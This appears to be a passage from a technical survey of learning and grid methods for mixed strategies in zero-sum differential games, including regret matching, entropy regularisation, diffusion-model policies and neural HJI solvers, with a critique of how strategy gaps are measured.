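The test system has two state variables. (Liao and colleagues let their first player maximise, so the roles are exchanged here.) With u and v between −1 and 1, the dynamics are

x₁' = −(x₁ + x₂ + v)³ and x₂' = −(x₂ − x₁ + u)³,

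and the running cost is 1 + 10 sin(4uv) + x₁² − x₂². The sine term creates the interaction between the controls. On its own it would not require randomising, because either player can make it zero by playing 0. The players have to mix because they also want to steer the state.

The grid has 257 × 257 states, and each player has 41 actions. Liao and colleagues compare their method with two deterministic controllers, one based on the upper value and one on the lower value. The table gives the average payoff over 100 simulations of ten time units each.

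| Player 1's controller | Player 2: upper value | Player 2: lower value | Player 2: regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper value | 16.70 | 10.42 | 11.63 |
| lower value | 15.23 | 11.56 | 11.74 |
| regret matching | 7.56 | 8.18 | 8.51 |

Regret matching helps player 1, who minimizes the payoff, a great deal. Against these three opponents, it keeps the payoff to at most 8.51, whereas the deterministic controllers let it reach 16.70 and 15.23. Player 2, who maximizes the payoff, gains less. Its lowest payoff is 8.51 with regret matching, compared with 7.56 and 8.18 with the deterministic controllers. In a second game, which has a pure saddle point, every pairing of controllers gave almost the same payoff.

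The standard convergence theorem for regret matching applies to each table separately. It does not cover interpolation between grid states, stopping after finitely many plays, or using a one-unit horizon in a ten-unit game. Because the game has only two state variables, Liao and colleagues could have computed the opponent's best reply by backward recursion. Over ten time units, this would take about 56 billion payoff evaluations, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

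### Rewarding randomness

Another way to stop the circling is to reward each player for being random. The usual reward is a number λ, called the temperature, times the entropy of the player's distribution, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Near the fair coin in matching pennies, the reward changes the equations to

a' = −b − λa and b' = a − λb,

so the distance from the fair coin shrinks like e^(−λt). If the players take simultaneous steps, η must be below 2λ/(1 + λ²), so a lower temperature needs smaller steps.

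For static games with continuous actions, *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponentially fast convergence when the temperature is fixed. The limit is the equilibrium of the game with the entropy reward, which usually differs from the original game's equilibrium.

In the game x' = (u − v)², for example, player 1 plays 0 without the reward, and player 2 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability. With the reward, player 1 uses a density proportional to e^(−u²/λ), which spreads out around 0, and player 2 uses one proportional to e^(v²/λ), which has peaks at −1 and 1. For T = 1, using these densities worsens the players' results in the original game by the following amounts.

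| Temperature λ | Player 1's strategy gap | Player 2's strategy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The reward smooths player 2's coin, but it also makes player 1 randomise for no strategic reason.

Continuous-time research has concentrated on games where neither player needs to randomise. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies a noisy system that can also jump or switch to a different regime. The value is quadratic in the state, and the instantaneous payoff is convex in player 1's action and concave in player 2's. If player 1's action u enters this payoff through du² + ku, player 1's best density is proportional to e^(−(du² + ku)/λ), where λ is the temperature. This is a normal distribution with mean −k/(2d) and variance λ/(2d), so the variance shrinks to zero as the entropy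 reward is removed.

This randomness helps a learning program try different actions, but it does not hide private information. In the linear-quadratic games of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, player 2 randomises because the opponent cannot react during the commitment interval. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for N-Player Stochastic Differential Games with Exploratory Policies* (2026) confirms that researchers understand continuous-time entropy-regularised games mainly in special cases, such as linear-quadratic ones.

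### Mixtures and diffusion models

A single normal distribution cannot approximate a strategy that chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) therefore gives each player several normal distributions and a probability for each. The program learns the means, spreads and probabilities together from self-play.

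Some learning methods prevent circling by penalising each player for moving away from a reference strategy, called the magnet. From time to time, the current strategy becomes the new magnet, so the penalty does not keep the players at a biased solution permanently. In matching pennies with a squared-distance penalty of strength 1, for example, each change of magnet reduces the distance from the fair coin by 29 per cent.

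Kubíček and colleagues tested the method on static games, small poker games, Blotto games with three or five turns, and full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They compared it with policy space response oracles, an algorithm that trains best replies and adds them to a growing collection. The method either matched that algorithm's final performance with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples or did better. With more training, policy space response oracles sometimes came closer to equilibrium, because the method's fixed number of normal distributions cannot represent every strategy. In hold'em, the program won 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the poker program Slumbot over 900,000 hands, with a margin of error of 36.7 thousandths, so the two were about equally strong.

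The convergence theorems cover only a single normal distribution per player, and no theorem covers the mixtures that Kubíček and colleagues ran. The bound on the strategy gap also assumes that the payoff is convex in the minimising player's action and concave in the maximising player's, and such games have pure equilibria.

*DiffNash* (Wang, Satish et al., 2026) uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action through many small corrections. In each round, the program draws actions from the current strategy and evaluates them against the opponent. It then retrains the model, weighting each action by e^(r/η), where r is the action's payoff and η controls how much the strategy changes. This makes good actions more common without forcing the program to pick a single best one. To save time, the program also reuses old actions and corrects for changes in the strategy since it drew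 them.

The main tests are static. In a forest security game, a defender chooses up to five patrol points and an attacker chooses the same number of targets, so each player chooses at most ten coordinates. Strategies from earlier neural methods often placed all the guards in one patch of forest or in a narrow ring. Averaged over six settings, the measured sum of the strategy gaps was 320 for the new method, compared with about 497 for the best earlier one.

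In four Blotto games, the average measured gap fell from 1.23 to 0.92, though in two of them an earlier diffusion method, DiffFP, had a slightly smaller gap. The largest test, a market game with 30-dimensional actions, had a single pure equilibrium, so it shows little about mixing. The known convergence theorem assumes exact updates and applies to the average of the strategies over all rounds, whereas the program approximates each update with a trained network.

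### Neural networks for the HJI equation

A network can learn the value function instead of a strategy. The program samples random states and times, computes how far the network is from satisfying the HJI equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce this error, called the residual. This method needs no grid, but a small residual does not guarantee that the learned value is correct.

Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, tested this on a chase whose value they know exactly. The pursuer has speed 1.2 and the evader has speed 1, on a circle or on its two- or four-dimensional counterpart, a torus. The value is the time until capture, up to the time τ that remains, and it satisfies

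∂V/∂τ = 1 − 0.2‖∇V‖.

A zigzag with slopes of 5 and −5 that does not change with τ also satisfies this equation except at its corners, where random samples almost never land. A smooth network has to round the corners, but the rounded regions can be arbitrarily narrow. The viscosity conditions rule out the zigzag's false valleys, but the training loss does not include those conditions.

Jimenez and colleagues trained each of four kinds of network ten times on each of the three spaces. The table gives the median share of states where the value was within 5 per cent of the truth, or within 0.05 where the true value was below 1.

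| What the network knows about the space | Circle | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic waves as inputs | 44% | 33% | 16% |
| A penalty for differences across the edges | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| A minimum over the pursuer's periodic images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The shortest distance to the pursuer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network with periodic waves converged to a wrong solution in all 30 runs, although its residuals were small. Players who followed its gradient could make serious mistakes, because the pursuer would mistake a false minimum for a place where capture is near. The network given the shortest distance succeeded in all 30 runs, but in most games nobody knows such a helpful quantity in advance.

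Jimenez and colleagues detect false valleys without knowing the true value by checking whether the network curves upwards too sharply anywhere. The test works because the Hamiltonian of this game is convex in the gradient. The players' controls also enter the dynamics separately, so neither player needs to randomise.

Yang, Gim and Kim (2025) address nonconvex Hamiltonians in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*. But a Hamiltonian can be nonconvex even when the Isaacs condition holds, as with |p₂| − |p₁| when each player controls one component of the velocity. If the condition fails, the network has to satisfy the equation with the mixed Hamiltonian, so the program must solve a matrix game at every sampled point. There still seems to be no neural solver designed for games where the condition fails.

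### What a trained opponent can prove

These experiments differ in how close they come to a differential game and in how they test the result.

| Work | Kind of game | Evidence about the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | static | local regret |
| Martin and Sandholm | static, some with observations | best reply on a grid of actions |
| Peters and colleagues | motion in discrete time, with whole paths as actions | tournament |
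| Liao and colleagues | differential game on a grid | tournament |
| Kubíček and colleagues | static and turn-based | exact gap in the smallest poker game, trained opponents elsewhere |
| Wang and colleagues | static | search for a best reply |
| Jimenez and colleagues | true differential game without mixing | comparison with the known value |

The case for learning is that it can handle games too large for any grid, such as the forest game with ten numbers per player. It also produces a strategy that a player can use immediately, whereas a player with a value function must still solve a stage game.

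The case against learning mixed strategies from simulated play is that nobody can tell how good the resulting strategy is. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on the strategy gap, so if it finds no profitable reply, the strategy may be good or the opponent may be weak. Kubíček and colleagues measured negative gaps for some Blotto strategies. A true gap can't be negative, so their trained opponents must have missed better replies. Their hold'em program beat a standard poker test called local best response by a wide margin, but this shows only that the test found no weakness.

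The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Wang and colleagues point out that moving a guard slightly in a large forest often leaves the payoff unchanged, which caused one of the earlier methods to go wrong. Their own search for a best reply improves candidates through small random changes, so it may get stuck for the same reason, and a strategy could then appear better only because its weaknesses are harder to find.

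Small games with known answers would help show how far to trust these tests. In the game x' = uv with payoff x(T)², the value and the best reply to any fixed probabilities are easy to compute. A researcher could train both a strategy and an opponent on this game, then compare the gap the opponent finds with the true gap.
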